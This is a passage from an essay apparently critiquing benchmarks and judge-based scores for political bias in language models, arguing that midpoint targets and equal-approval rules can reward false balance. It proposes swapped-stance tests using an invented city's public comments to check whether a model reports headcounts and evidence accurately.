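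Phan and colleagues define bias as inconsistency and accept that a strong stance need not be biased. For example, a person who hates cats is not biased against them if they dislike all other animals just as much. They also accept that each of the rhetorical techniques may be defensible in a particular answer, but argue that bias shows up in the overall pattern. This is a good reason to look at many topics together. If a model is more sceptical of the left on some topics and of the right on others, and the evidence explains each case, there is no reason to call it politically biased.

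That defence doesn't fully apply to their sentiment score, which averages how much the answers in each pair diverge, apparently without regard to which side benefits. Justified differences that favour the left on one topic and the right on another would both lower the score instead of cancelling out. In training, the researchers generate a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer for each topic, and the judge gives the most credit to a response midway between them. The midpoint may be a sensible target on a question of values, but if one of the answers contains a false claim about traffic, moving halfway towards it makes a response worse. The list of faults could lead the judge to notice the false balance, but the scale still places the ideal in the middle.

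Maximum equal approval runs into the problem through its raters. Suppose an answer about the congestion charge can either include the economists' forecast or omit it, with these approval scores:

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the forecast | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Omits the forecast | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 |

Neither answer gets higher ratings from both sides, so both stay on the frontier, and the rule chooses the one that omits the forecast. If supporters disliked the omission enough to rate that answer 0.50, its gap would become 0.16 and the rule would choose the answer with the forecast. The choice depends on how much supporters dislike the omission, regardless of whether the forecast is sound.

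Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments and to weak versions of their own side's case, so that seeking approval from both sides will push models towards accuracy. They acknowledge that this is a hypothesis for future work. It seems plausible when each side knows the relevant facts, but less so when the most important evidence comes from a study that few supporters have read, because most of them won't notice if a model omits it.

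The researchers also limit the definition's scope by choosing 20 policy questions that depend on values. They distinguish "do you favor carbon taxes?" from factual questions such as "is climate change occurring?" This excludes the most obvious cases of false balance, but not every factual dispute. Nearly all the economists on Koehler's panel agreed that a carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than rules do, so an answer about the tax should present both positions fairly without implying that economists are evenly divided on that point.

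Stray and colleagues make a similar point when they argue that facts and values are deeply entangled in most controversies. They take this as a reason to give several perspectives even where facts are involved, since people also disagree about which sources to trust. That is a good reason to explain why some people reject a forecast, but it doesn't justify describing the forecast's support inaccurately, and a rating of the whole answer can't distinguish between the two.

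### No test checks the headcount

None of these tests checks whether a headcount in an answer is correct. PARETO's participants rated answers without poll results to compare them with, and the paired-prompt grader scores depth, acknowledgement of other views and refusals. OvertonBench measures which views appear, not how many people hold them. A judge using Phan and colleagues' list could recognise a false claim of consensus if it happened to have the true figures, but the test doesn't separately score whether a stated number matches a poll or a set of comments. The fairness measures for summaries come closer, because some compare a summary's mix of views with the input's. But they mostly measure how much space each view gets, so a summary could pass while stating the wrong percentage.

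A direct test would be simple to build. The tester would give a model the invented city's 1,000 comments, of which 800 oppose the charge, and ask what the commenters think, then repeat the question with the stances swapped. The tester knows the right number in both versions and can check whether the model reports it, identifies the group correctly and mentions the copied letters. Comparing the two answers would also reveal unequal wording, such as "overwhelming opposition" in one and "majority support" in the other.

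The same method could test how a model handles evidence. In one version, ten of twelve economists and most of the car counts would point to less traffic, and in the other they would point to no change, with the rest of the material kept the same. A model that follows the evidence should reverse its conclusion about traffic, and one that leans towards either side would be slower to reverse in one direction than in the other. A model that calls every dispute evenly balanced would fail because it would give the same answer both times.
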